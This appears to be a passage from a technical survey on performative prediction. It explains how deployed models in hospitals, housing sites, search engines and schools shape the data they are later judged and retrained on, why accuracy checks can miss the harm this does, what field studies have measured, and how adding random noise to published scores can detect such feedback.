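The assumption of an affine response excludes many decisions with a threshold. In a simplified version of the intensive-care loop that Adam and colleagues simulated, a group of patients has a 30% risk of death with treatment. Doctors withdraw treatment whenever the predicted risk is at least 50%, and every untreated patient dies. If the model predicts 30%, doctors continue treatment and 30% of the patients die, so retraining leaves the prediction unchanged. If it mistakenly predicts 60%, doctors withdraw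 treatment and all the patients die, so every later model predicts 100%.

The doctors' decision can turn a survivor into a death but never the reverse. Both 30% and 100% are therefore stable predictions, and the first model's error determines which one retraining settles on. More data would not help, because the problem is not a weak signal. With ten separate groups like this one, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 stable models, and only one gives the correct risk with treatment for every group. The other 1,023 overstate that risk for at least one group, even though they predict exactly how many patients die.

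If doctors follow only a share $q$ of the model's warnings, the recorded death rate for flagged patients is 0.3 + 0.7$q$. When $q$ is less than about 29%, this rate is below the 50% threshold, and the next model stops flagging the group.

Choosing the performatively optimal model would be harmful here. With full trust, a model that predicts certain death for every patient makes no errors, because every patient dies. To avoid this, the hospital would have to include deaths in the loss as well as prediction errors.

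### Stability without weak feedback

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves a result that holds however people respond to predictions, as long as the owner chooses at random among several models each time.

The proof concerns algorithms that update a model round by round. An algorithm's regret is the total loss of the models it used minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, both measured on the data that arrived. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero whatever data arrives. Retraining on all the data collected so far is no-regret when the loss is strongly curved.

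Suppose that such an algorithm has produced $T$ models, and that the owner now gives each an equal chance of making any prediction. The theorem states that, on the data this mixture produces, no single replacement model would have an expected loss lower by more than

$$\frac{\text{regret after } T \text{ rounds}}{T}$$

Each model in the mixture produces, on average, the same kind of data as it did when the algorithm first used it. Low regret means that no single model would have done much better on those data, and the remaining sampling noise averages out. This argument also works when several institutions' models affect one another's data. When the data depend on the whole history of deployed models, it gives a similar guarantee for the sequence of models, measured on the data they produced.

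The example with no stable model shows what randomising achieves. Retraining on only the latest outcome gave 1, 0, 1, 0. Retraining on the average of all past outcomes instead gives

$$1,\; 0,\; \tfrac12,\; \tfrac13,\; \tfrac12,\; \tfrac25,\; \tfrac12,\; \tfrac37,\; \dots$$

The predictions approach one half while the outcomes keep alternating. Half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so no fixed prediction would do better than one half. In this example, the mixture also approaches the optimal model.

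The paper concludes that common algorithms prevent runaway feedback loops. This is true if "runaway" means that the owner always has a reason to replace the model, but the predictions can still end up far from what they would have been without feedback. In the intensive-care example, a hospital that starts with the mistaken prediction and retrains on all its records will soon predict death for the whole group. Its regret will be almost zero, because no other model would have predicted better on those records. The theorem guarantees this low regret even when the model has caused the deaths it predicts.

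Reaching a stable mixture can also take many deployments. For losses with little curvature, getting ten times closer to stability may require deploying a hundred times as many models. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their algorithm uses the data from each deployment to rule out a portion of the possible weights. Each tenfold improvement then adds a roughly fixed number of deployments, proportional to the number of weights. The algorithm would therefore suit a logistic regression with ten features much better than a neural network with millions of weights.

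Farina and Perdomo also show that an owner can stop randomising if the ratio in Perdomo and colleagues' condition is at most 1. Averaging the weights of the models in the new algorithm's mixture then gives a single stable model. Threshold decisions often fail that condition, and in the alternating example no single stable model exists, so the owner would have to keep choosing among models at random.

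## Why can accuracy checks miss the loop?

An accuracy check compares a model's predictions with what happened afterwards, even when the predictions influenced what happened. If doctors withdraw treatment because the model mistakenly predicted that a patient would die, and the patient then dies, the check counts the prediction as correct. It also counts a correct warning as a false alarm if the warning leads doctors to save the patient.

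### An accurate model that harms patients

Predictions can do harm even when they are right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise giving it to fewer people. The hospital decides to reserve it for the patients who are likely to live longest, because they have the most time to benefit. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. People with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model correctly predicts a lower chance of survival for them, and the hospital stops treating them.

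But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would have helped and gives it to patients who gain nothing from it. The researchers trained the model on records of patients who all had radiotherapy, so it predicts how long people live with treatment and contains no information about how long they would live without it.

Suppose the hospital has 500 patients with slow-growing tumours and 500 with fast-growing tumours. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 80% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

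| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: survive / die | 400 / 100 | 400 / 100 |
| Fast-growing: survive / die | 200 / 300 | 100 / 400 |
| Share of survivors who had the higher score | 67% | 80% |
| Share of deaths that had the lower score | 75% | 80% |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.80 |

When a model gives only two different scores, its AUC is the average of the two percentages in the table. The new policy causes 100 extra deaths and raises the AUC from 0.71 to 0.80. The model's scores have not changed, but the two groups' outcomes now differ more, so the scores better separate those who survive from those who die.

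### When a higher AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens in a simple setting with two groups of patients, whose proportions stay the same after deployment. Before deployment, the hospital treats either everyone or no one. Afterward, it treats only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. A deployment is harmful if either group does worse than before, which happens exactly when the hospital withdraws a treatment that was helping a group or introduces one that hurts it. This condition does not depend on the model's accuracy on old records, so a good test result before deployment does not guarantee that the deployment will be safe.

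They also prove that if the hospital treats only the patients with the best prognosis, and the treatment never makes either group worse off, the AUC will stay the same or rise. This is true whether the hospital used to treat everybody, so that the new policy takes a helpful treatment away from some patients, or used to treat nobody, so that the new policy gives it to some.

To tell harm from benefit, we have to know which group's treatment changed. The old policy treated everyone the same, so the new one changes treatment for only one group. A rise in AUC means that the groups' outcomes have moved apart. If the hospital changed treatment for the group with the worse prognosis, that group must be doing even worse, and if it changed treatment for the other group, that group must be doing even better. A fall in AUC means that the group whose treatment changed is doing better in the first case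 and worse in the second.

A fall in AUC can therefore accompany better outcomes. Suppose the same hospital had at first given nobody radiotherapy, then used the model to identify the patients most likely to die and gave them radiotherapy. The figures would move from the right-hand column of the table to the left-hand one, since survival among patients with slow-growing tumours is the same either way. The AUC would fall from 0.80 to 0.71, and 100 more people would survive. If the hospital switched off any model whose AUC fell by that much, it would switch off a model that was helping patients.

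In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful deployments that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects. The experiments don't measure how often this happens in hospitals. But doctors do follow the kind of policy the researchers worry about, using prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, partly to avoid overtreating patients who seem unlikely to benefit.

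Few hospitals treat everybody or nobody before deploying a model, and real models use more than one yes-or-no feature. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend their rule only for looking back at a model that a hospital deployed without a proper evaluation.

### Prevented events that look like false alarms

Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It predicts whether a patient will develop low blood pressure, a sign of septic shock, within six hours. When the predicted risk is high, clinicians give fluids and a steroid. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never falls, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

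For example, suppose the model correctly gives 100 patients a 60% risk of low blood pressure without extra treatment, and treating them halves that risk. Only 30 of them develop low blood pressure, so the model appears to have predicted twice the true risk. The other 70 look like false alarms in the records. The treatment protected about 30 of these 70 patients, but nobody can tell which ones without knowing what would have happened to each patient if untreated.

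The more effectively clinicians treat the patients a model flags, the less accurate the model appears. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a published hospital model whose AUC was 0.86. They set one probability that clinicians would intervene when the model flagged an untreated patient, and another that the intervention would prevent the bad outcome. As both probabilities approached 100%, the measured AUC fell to 0.24, although the model's ability to predict outcomes without treatment had not changed. The AUC could fall below 0.5, the level of guessing, because the patients with high scores had become safer than many of those with low scores.

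One measure is still valid if the model affects care only through its alerts. Patients without an alert then get the same care as before, so the share of them who stay well is a fair test of the model. The measure is no longer valid if staff give less attention to patients with low scores.

Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often clinicians follow the model's recommendations. If clinicians usually follow them and the model seems inaccurate, the treatment may have prevented the outcomes the model predicted. But the same pattern could appear if the model overestimates risk and the treatment does nothing. The adherence rate can't distinguish between these explanations without evidence that the treatment works.

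### Test sets and silent trials

A test set from before deployment shows how well the model predicts outcomes when people work as they did before they had its scores. It can reveal a badly built model, but not how people will use the scores. If the model is frozen, its result on that test set will never change. For example, if the builders of the commercial-intent classifier keep a file of old queries with their old click costs, the classifier will always give those queries the same scores, no matter how much the loop has shifted its scores for live queries.

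In a silent trial, the model makes predictions about new cases as they arrive, but nobody who makes decisions sees them. The predictions therefore can't influence the outcomes, and researchers can check whether the model works on current data. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery for a blockage. On images held back from the original data, its AUC was 0.90. On new patients it was 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney. The main cause was a difference in image file formats. After the researchers converted the new images to the old format, the AUC rose to about 0.85. After they retrained the model, it was 0.91 in a second silent trial.

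A silent trial can also show how many alerts a model would produce and whether it works equally well for different groups. But Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that it can't show whether patients do better once staff act on the predictions. The radiotherapy model would have passed a silent trial, because the hospital would have kept treating everyone and the predictions would have come true. The commercial-intent classifier was in effect running silently until the ads team found its scores, so no check before then could have detected the loop, which hadn't formed yet.

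A model can also influence care during a silent trial if clinicians see its output. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, nurse practitioner Mandy Rickard oversaw a kidney model during its silent trial and learned to anticipate its output. Over three years, the share of children with swollen kidneys whom she sent for invasive nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%, according to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*. The hospital attributes the fall to her exposure to the model and reports no other change in her practice. However, the data cover only one clinician and have no comparison group, so experience may explain some of the fall.

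If it is right, the change may have been good for the children, but it complicates the test. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as blocked if the child eventually had surgery, which is partly a clinical decision. If clinicians start to judge images the way a model does, their decisions will agree with it more often, and its measured accuracy will rise. The influence may also continue after the model is no longer used. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people who had worked with a biased AI on a simulated diagnosis task kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it.

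### Calibration and drift alarms

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen, so that 40% of patients with a predicted survival of 40% survive. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive. A calibration check on live data would reveal this error, which the AUC doesn't show.

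The usual response is to recalibrate the model by lowering its prediction to 20%. The model would then pass both checks, with an AUC of 0.80 and perfectly accurate probabilities, but the hospital would still withhold a treatment that would double these patients' chance of survival. The model would also be performatively stable, since retraining would not change it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if their two-group model was calibrated on the old records and changes who gets treated, it can stay calibrated only if the change does not affect the predicted outcome. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This conclusion is too strong, because treatment can matter for reasons other than the predicted outcome. If the hospital had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have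 stayed at 80% and 40%. The predictions and the AUC of 0.71 would also have stayed the same, but 500 people would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them.

A model can stay calibrated while its use helps some patients and harms others. Suppose 200 patients each have a predicted 40% risk of a bad outcome, and a new treatment lowers the risk to 20% for half of them but raises it to 60% for the rest. There are still 80 bad outcomes in total, as predicted.

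A drift alarm goes off when a model's inputs or its accuracy change by more than a set amount. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, recommend such monitoring because it can catch gradual, unplanned changes, such as a shift in how common a disease is. They also describe systems that update automatically when an alarm goes off. In the sepsis example, the alarm would correctly signal a change, but an automatic update would train the model to rate high-risk patients as fairly safe. In the radiotherapy example, an alarm for a falling AUC would never go off, and neither would one that monitored tumour growth rates, because the patients are the same as before.

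Checks can also miss the loop because of timing. In the constant-baseline example, the commercial-intent score moved most at the first refresh, so an alarm that compares each refresh with the previous one would go off almost immediately or not at all. Telling a loop from outside drift requires tests designed for that purpose.

### Comparing outcomes with and without the model

The alternative is to ask what difference the deployment makes:

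$$\text{effect of deployment} = \text{average outcome with the model} - \text{average outcome without it}$$

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best way to measure this. Researchers randomly choose which caregivers can use the model, then compare the outcomes of all their patients. If half of a large group of hospitals adopted the radiotherapy policy, 50% of their patients would survive six months, compared with 60% in the other hospitals. The hospitals with the model would have a higher AUC despite their lower survival rate. Randomising whole teams also reduces the risk that clinicians will apply what they learned from the model to patients in the comparison group, as Rickard's experience suggests they might.

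The result depends on both the model and how people respond to it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, separate three steps between a prediction and an outcome: whether the clinician considers the recommendation, what the clinician decides, and whether the patient receives the intended treatment. If doctors randomly overruled half of the radiotherapy model's recommendations to withhold treatment, there would be 50 extra deaths instead of 100. The effect also depends on which patients the doctors make exceptions for, so the overall rate of overruling isn't enough to predict it.

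Measuring outcomes in a trial doesn't settle every question about accuracy either. The ads team might find in a trial that using the commercial-intent score increases revenue, but the analysts who use the same score to measure what searchers want would still have a biased measurement.

The main objection to trials is that they are hard to run. Researchers need about 13,500 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 9% at the usual 5% significance level. They need more if they randomise whole wards. An accuracy check needs only records that the hospital already has. Balcarcel and colleagues add that trials can take several years, during which patients and medical practice change, and that a result from one hospital may not hold in another.

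In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue that conventional trials suit these models badly because developers may have replaced a model by the time its trial ends. They also warn that a change in medical definitions, like the 2016 change in the definition of sepsis, would ruin a trial under way. This second point is weaker because a new definition would apply to both arms at once, so the comparison could still be fair, although the researchers would need to decide which definition to use. Fosset and colleagues favour continuous monitoring and trials that allow planned changes while they run.

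Withholding a model's predictions from some patients also raises an ethical objection, because it may put them at risk once staff rely on the model, as Ansari and colleagues note. This objection is strongest when good evidence already shows that the model helps. Before launch, nobody knows whether patients will be better off with or without the model.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) accepts that people should judge a model by its effects, but rejects comparing it with having no model, arguing that nobody can observe that situation after deployment. It recommends comparing the model with the organisation's current practice. The situation without a model is hard to observe when the model reaches everyone at once, but if some wards go without it for a while, their results show what happens on average without it.

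Researchers who can't run a trial can use cheaper methods. A hospital can compare outcomes before and after launch, but other policies may have changed in the meantime. If it introduces the model one ward at a time, it can compare wards that have the model with wards that don't yet have it over the same period. Researchers can also compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should be similar apart from the alert, but this measures the effect only on patients near the threshold. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* recommends target trial emulation, in which researchers write the protocol for the trial they would like to run and then imitate it as closely as they can with existing records.

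Existing records often lack the details needed to tell whether a prediction influenced treatment. A log may show that a score appeared on a screen but not whether the clinician considered it, and a clinician who followed the recommendation might have chosen the same treatment anyway. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that many studies of deployed models use before-and-after comparisons or similar designs, and that only a handful of cluster-randomised or staggered trials provide rigorous evidence.

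## Has this been measured in live systems?

Most of the figures so far come from simulations. Adam and colleagues, for example, changed the labels in old hospital records to imitate doctors who trusted a model, and Wager and colleagues added the feedback themselves in a pilot on a search engine. These studies show what a loop would do if people responded in a certain way, but researchers have to study a deployed system to find out how people actually respond.

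Feedback in a live system has three steps: someone acts on a prediction, the action changes the data, and the changed data alter the next prediction. Studies of online house-price estimates come closest to covering all three.

### House prices

Zillow, an American property website, publishes an estimated value, called a Zestimate, for about 104 million homes. A Zestimate is a dollar amount rather than a category, but it can affect later data in the same way a classifier's prediction can. A seller looks at the Zestimate before choosing an asking price, and Zillow's algorithm then uses the asking price and the sale price to value similar homes. If the first estimate was too high, the estimates for those homes could be too high as well.

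Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Nikhil Malik as having shown that Zestimates amplify pricing errors. But in the later version of that paper, *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, Malik and Manzoor (2023) say that their data support the two assumptions behind a theoretical model but do not confirm its conclusions.

The first assumption is that buyers and sellers rely on Zestimates. To test it, Malik and Manzoor used Zillow's updates to its algorithm, which changed the published estimates even when nothing about a home had changed. They found that a $10,000 rise in a home's Zestimate raised its expected sale price by about $1,500. The second assumption is that the algorithm learns from recent sales. When a home sold for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes were at least $2,000 higher. The second figure is a correlation, so part of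 it may reflect rising demand across the neighbourhood.

Together, these figures suggest that an isolated error fades quickly. A $10,000 overestimate would add $1,500 to the sale price, which would add about $300 to the Zestimate of each similar home. Malik and Manzoor agree that errors in individual prices fade and do not cause bubbles.

They are more worried about the algorithm's confidence. Zillow judges its accuracy by comparing Zestimates with sale prices. Suppose a home is worth $400,000 and its Zestimate is $440,000. If the Zestimate pulls the price 15% of the way toward it, the home sells for $406,000, and Zillow records an error of $34,000 instead of $40,000. Zillow then publishes a narrower range around its estimates, people trust the estimates more, and the recorded errors shrink again. In the theoretical model, this continues until homes sell for exactly their Zestimates, which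 by then are unrelated to what buyers would otherwise have paid.

There is little evidence for this spiral. When Zillow updated its algorithm in June 2021, the average published range widened from 22.7% to 24.7% of a home's value, even though the average error fell from 4.4% to 3.4%. The old ranges may have been too narrow. But Malik and Manzoor call this evidence anecdotal, and ranges can be too narrow for reasons other than feedback.

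Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, traced more of the feedback loop. They saved the Zillow pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. Their main analysis covers 38,491 homes that went on sale.

The study used three updates to the Zestimate algorithm in 2019, each of which abruptly changed how Zestimates depended on things like floor area. Buyers and sellers are unlikely to have changed their own views of floor area in the same way at the same moment, so if prices followed the new Zestimates, the Zestimates were probably the cause. Comparing Zestimates with prices would not have been enough, because a desirable home has a high Zestimate and a high price whether or not one affects the other.

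A 1% higher Zestimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.73%, or by 0.58% when Fu and colleagues looked only at homes listed within about a month of an update. Among homes with the same asking price, a 1% higher Zestimate after listing raised the sale price by 0.08%. This second estimate excludes any effect through the asking price, and it is less certain because it comes from only 1,059 sales. When Fu and colleagues left out the June update, it fell to 0.05% and was no longer statistically significant.

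For the last link, the researchers relied partly on Zillow's statement that its algorithm uses asking and sale prices. They also saw Zestimates jump towards the asking price just after a home was listed. To check that Zillow and the seller weren't both reacting to the same news, they compared pages saved the day before a listing with pages saved the day after. A 1% higher asking price went with a 0.539% higher Zestimate the day before and a 0.565% higher one the day after. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small and only just statistically significant.

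Fu and colleagues then used their estimates to simulate 10,000 similar homes and raised every Zestimate, by 20% on average. Prices jumped, then returned to their original level after about 60 simulated weeks. Each response was smaller than the change that caused it, as in a loop with a slope below 1, and errors in individual homes cancelled out when the algorithm averaged over many of them. Fu and colleagues conclude that the loop does not make errors persist. This is convincing for a one-off disturbance, but if the algorithm undervalued a certain type of home at every update, the error would recur and the loop would enlarge it.

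Fu and colleagues also looked for the same fading in real prices. After the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020, homes already on the market sold for more than expected in some postcodes and less than expected in others. In May and June, newly listed homes in the first group of postcodes sold for about 5% more than those in the second, after adjusting for the homes' characteristics. By the end of the year, that gap had disappeared. The gap in Zestimates was 4.8% in May and June and still 4.0% in November and December, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Fu and colleagues say that both gaps disappeared, but the data can't show whether the Zestimate gap did. Estate agents also set prices by looking at recent sales, so a shock could have spread or faded without Zillow.

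*Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* (2024) uses simulations to argue that AI estimates push house prices up but not down in a seller's market, because owners and rival bidders recognize when an estimate is too low. The paper conjectures that this effect was a major cause of the recent rise in American house prices. Fu and colleagues' regressions don't test for this asymmetry, because they treat rises and falls in the Zestimate as having equal and opposite effects.

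Published estimates can also help a market. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* notes that Zestimates tend to be more accurate in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. The study still found that they benefited the market overall and reduced socioeconomic inequality in Pittsburgh, as Miller reports in *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market*.

### Search results

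If a search engine ranks pages partly by how often people click on them, the strength of the feedback loop depends on how much a page's position affects its clicks. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this effect in an experiment prompted by the European Commission's antitrust case against Google for favouring its own price-comparison service.

Researchers recruited 85 people to install a browser extension. Each time a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the results page for about 40 milliseconds, chose an arrangement at random, and moved or hid items before the page appeared. Over five months, it recorded 56,971 clicks, of which they kept 45,625. Almost 99% were on Google.

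When the extension swapped the top two Google results, the usual top result's share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%, a 44% drop. When it moved that result down two places, the share fell by more than half. Ads and shopping boxes at the top of the page made the effect larger. On pages where Google normally shows a shopping box, adding ads and boxes and moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by 66%. The researchers recruited people they knew and trusted, so the participants do not represent all users. However, the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a move of two places.

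This experiment measures only the link from action to data. The extension moved the results itself, so the study doesn't show how a classifier's scores affect rankings. The researchers also couldn't see whether the clicks changed Google's later rankings. In every arrangement tested, the top result received the most clicks on average, which suggests that a search engine that ranked results by raw clicks would keep whichever result it had already put first. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all these rankings as close to performatively stable. The clicks still contained some information about quality, since Google's usual top result received more clicks in first place than the other results did there.

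Position matters for advertisements too. *Performative Power* (2022) cites an observational study in which an ad in the first slot received 0.0048 more clicks per showing than it would have in the second. The second slot averaged 0.0233 clicks per showing, so the gain was 21%. Neither study measured the price of a click, the feature that changes in the commercial-intent example.

### A school warning system

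Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System is meant to make self-negating predictions. At the start of each school year, the state estimates how likely each pupil in grades 5 to 8 is to finish high school on time. It sorts pupils into low, moderate and high risk, gives schools the results, and advises them to help the high-risk group first. If the help works, some of these pupils will graduate on time despite the prediction.

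Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared pupils just on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. The pupils' scores were almost identical, so a difference in graduation rates would probably be due to the high-risk label. The researchers estimated that the label raised on-time graduation by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6.

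The label therefore had no clearly detectable effect, but that is weak evidence that it did nothing. A five-point difference is about as large as the gap between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. The comparison was also between two levels of warning, and pupils labelled moderate risk may have received some help.

It is mostly unclear whether schools acted on the predictions. About two thirds of districts regularly logged on to see them, but log-ins don't show whether a pupil then got a tutor or a counsellor. Perdomo and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of early-warning systems in 73 schools in the Midwest. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but the researchers found no effect on other measured outcomes, such as suspensions. Wisconsin's model uses absences as a feature, so a warning system might change a model's inputs even if it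 doesn't change who graduates.

The state retrains its models every year, so earlier predictions could affect later models after a long delay. The 2020–21 model for grade 8 was trained on data from pupils who were in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Schools could see predictions for the last three of those five cohorts, so any effect of the predictions on those pupils' graduation rates would be in the training data. Nobody has measured whether such an effect changed later predictions.

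The scores do understate pupils' chances. About 80% of white pupils with a predicted chance of around 35% graduated on time. Successful warnings would cause an error in this direction, but the 45-percentage-point gap is far larger than the estimated effect of the label at the cut-off, so most of it probably has another cause.

### Clinical models over two years

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models for 18 to 24 months after a large healthcare organisation deployed them. The organisation did not change the models' weights or thresholds. The first model gave ward teams a list of patients at risk of needing intensive care, and the second sent staff sepsis alerts. The third supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and the fourth estimated the risk of a bad outcome from scans.

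The table compares each model's results before launch with its results from the seventh month onwards. The calibration slope is 1 when the predictions are spread as widely as the outcomes justify, and below 1 when they are too extreme.

| Model | AUC before | AUC after | Calibration slope before | Calibration slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
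| Diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration worsened most in the intensive-care and sepsis models, which most directly prompt staff to act. Patients with very high scores had the predicted outcome less often than their scores implied, as would happen if staff were successfully treating flagged patients.

But these two models also had the largest increases in missing inputs, such as laboratory results that had not yet arrived. In both, missing inputs had the strongest association with worsening calibration. How often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts had no clear association with it. Feedback could still have occurred. If staff responded to alerts the same way every month, their response could affect outcomes without showing up in this comparison.

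The records could contain several feedback loops. Staff decide whether to transfer a patient to intensive care, so a high score might cause the transfer it predicts. The model could also cause some of the missing inputs. If staff respond to an alert by ordering tests, more results will be pending when the model next runs.

Kopanitsa acknowledges that a model can influence the labels used to check it, but does not separate this influence from other causes of drift. The decline in performance alone is not evidence of a feedback loop, since a model can fall behind without one. When Williams and colleagues tested an unchanged hospital-admission model on old records, it did worse than retrained versions even though nobody had acted on its predictions.

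### Why complete loops are seldom measured

The next table shows how much of each loop researchers observed.

| Study | Prediction to action | Action to data | Data to next prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and Manzoor, house prices | Measured only through its effect on sale prices | Effect on sale prices measured | Correlation with the estimates of similar homes |
| Fu and colleagues, house prices | Effect on asking prices measured | Asking and sale prices observed; effect on sale prices uncertain | Supported by timing and Zillow's statements |
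| Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, search | Not studied | Measured in a randomised experiment | Not observed |
| Perdomo and colleagues, schools | Log-ins only | Effect on graduation estimated, but uncertain | Retraining documented, effect not measured |
| Kopanitsa, clinical models | Alert responses logged for two models | Not separated from other drift | Not separated from other drift |

The main difficulty is that a researcher needs an outside event that changes the predictions, and must then trace that change through people's decisions and the recorded outcomes into later predictions. Fu and colleagues cite the economists Bo Cowgill and Catherine Tucker on this point. The effect can become very small by the last step. In Malik and Manzoor's figures, a $10,000 change in one home's Zestimate changes each similar home's Zestimate by about $300. Zillow reports a median error of 6.9% for homes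 not on the market, or about $20,000 on a $300,000 home. A researcher would need a very large sample to detect a $300 effect among errors of that size.

Outside researchers may also lack some of the evidence. A search company can see how clicks enter its ranking system, but outsiders see only the results page. Fu and colleagues had no inside information about Zillow's algorithm and lacked many Austin sale prices because Texas doesn't require sellers to disclose them.

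Other things change while researchers wait for a model's effect to show up in later data. In Hardt's watch-time example, two retrainings were enough to calculate the resting point of 10. If a temporary change in viewers' tastes had raised the third prediction from 18.1 to 18.3, the same calculation would have given 16.7. Hardt shows that when the outside world is drifting, successive retrainings cannot isolate the model's influence without further assumptions about the drift.

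The owner may also change the model. Zillow's updates allowed Fu and colleagues to measure how people responded to Zestimates, but each update also replaced the algorithm that would have produced the next round of estimates. Zillow sometimes recalculates its published history of Zestimates with the new algorithm, so the history doesn't reliably show what buyers and sellers saw at the time. Fu and colleagues knew what people had seen only because they had been saving the pages throughout.

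## How can a feedback loop be detected?

Researchers studying Zillow had to wait for the company to change its algorithm. The owner of a classifier can create a similar change by randomly altering the published predictions, then check whether later predictions change as a result.

### Why correlation is not enough

An owner can't tell how much feedback there is just by comparing each query's score with its next one, because high scores tend to follow high scores even without feedback. A query that attracts buyers in March usually attracts them in April too. Suppose that nobody uses the commercial-intent scores, that the queries' underlying log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, and that each refresh adds independent chance variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. The straight line that best predicts the next scores from the current ones (a regression) will have a slope of 0.8. If the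 ads team then starts using the scores and creates a feedback slope $\theta$ of 0.1, the regression slope will be 0.9 at the next refresh, and only 0.1 of that will be due to feedback.

Withholding the scores for some queries would be the cleanest experiment, but Wager and colleagues point out that other software may depend on a predictor so heavily that nobody knows how that software should behave without it. Their method still publishes a score for every query, but adds a small random number to each. That number is unrelated to the query's topic, its searchers or the time of year. If queries that got a positive number have higher scores on average at the next refresh, the published scores must be affecting the later ones.

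### Adding noise to the published scores

The method has four steps:

1. At a refresh, the owner computes each item's prediction $\hat{y}_i^{\,t}$ as usual and draws a random number $\nu_i^{\,t}$ from a normal distribution with mean zero.
2. The owner publishes $\hat{y}_i^{\,t} + \nu_i^{\,t}$ and keeps both the original prediction and the noise private.
3. At the next refresh, the owner collects new features and computes the new prediction $\hat{y}_i^{\,t+1}$.
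4. The owner regresses the new predictions on the old noise. The slope of the line is the estimate of $\theta$.

With linear feedback, the new prediction is

$$\hat{y}_i^{\,t+1} = \hat{y}_i^{\,t+1}[\varnothing] + \theta\,\hat{y}_i^{\,t} + \theta\,\nu_i^{\,t}$$

The first two terms have no relation to the noise, because the owner drew it at random. The covariance between the new prediction and the noise is therefore $\theta$ times the variance of the noise, and dividing by that variance gives the slope:

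$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\text{Cov}(\hat{y}^{\,t+1},\, \nu^{\,t})}{\text{Var}(\nu^{\,t})}$$

The first two terms still vary from item to item, which makes the estimate uncertain. If their combined standard deviation is $\sigma$, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma_\nu$, and the $n$ items vary independently, then

$$\text{standard error of } \hat{\theta} \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_\nu\sqrt{n}}$$

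With 100,000 queries, a natural spread of 0.5 and a noise spread of 0.25, the standard error is 0.5/(0.25 × 316), or about 0.006, so $\theta$ could be estimated from a single refresh to within about 0.012. If $\theta$ is 0.3, a query that receives a typical amount of noise, 0.25, will have a next score only 0.075 higher on average. Ordinary variation would hide an increase that small in any one query, but the effect would be easy to detect across all 100,000.

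Adding more noise gives a better measurement of feedback but makes the published predictions worse, as Chamandy and colleagues describe. Noise of 0.25 turns a probability of 50% into 56%. If the ads team fetches candidates in proportion to the odds, it also increases the average number of candidates by about 3%, because a positive draw raises the odds by more than an equal negative draw lowers them. Halving the noise reduces these effects, but the owner then needs four times as many queries for the same precision. If the harm depends mainly on the largest published error, Wager and colleagues suggest adding or subtracting a fixed amount at random, which avoids the rare large draws of a normal distribution.

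The owner also has to keep the original scores out of every file and log that another team might read. A team that uses the original scores creates feedback unrelated to the noise, and the regression will miss it.

### Using the current prediction to reduce uncertainty

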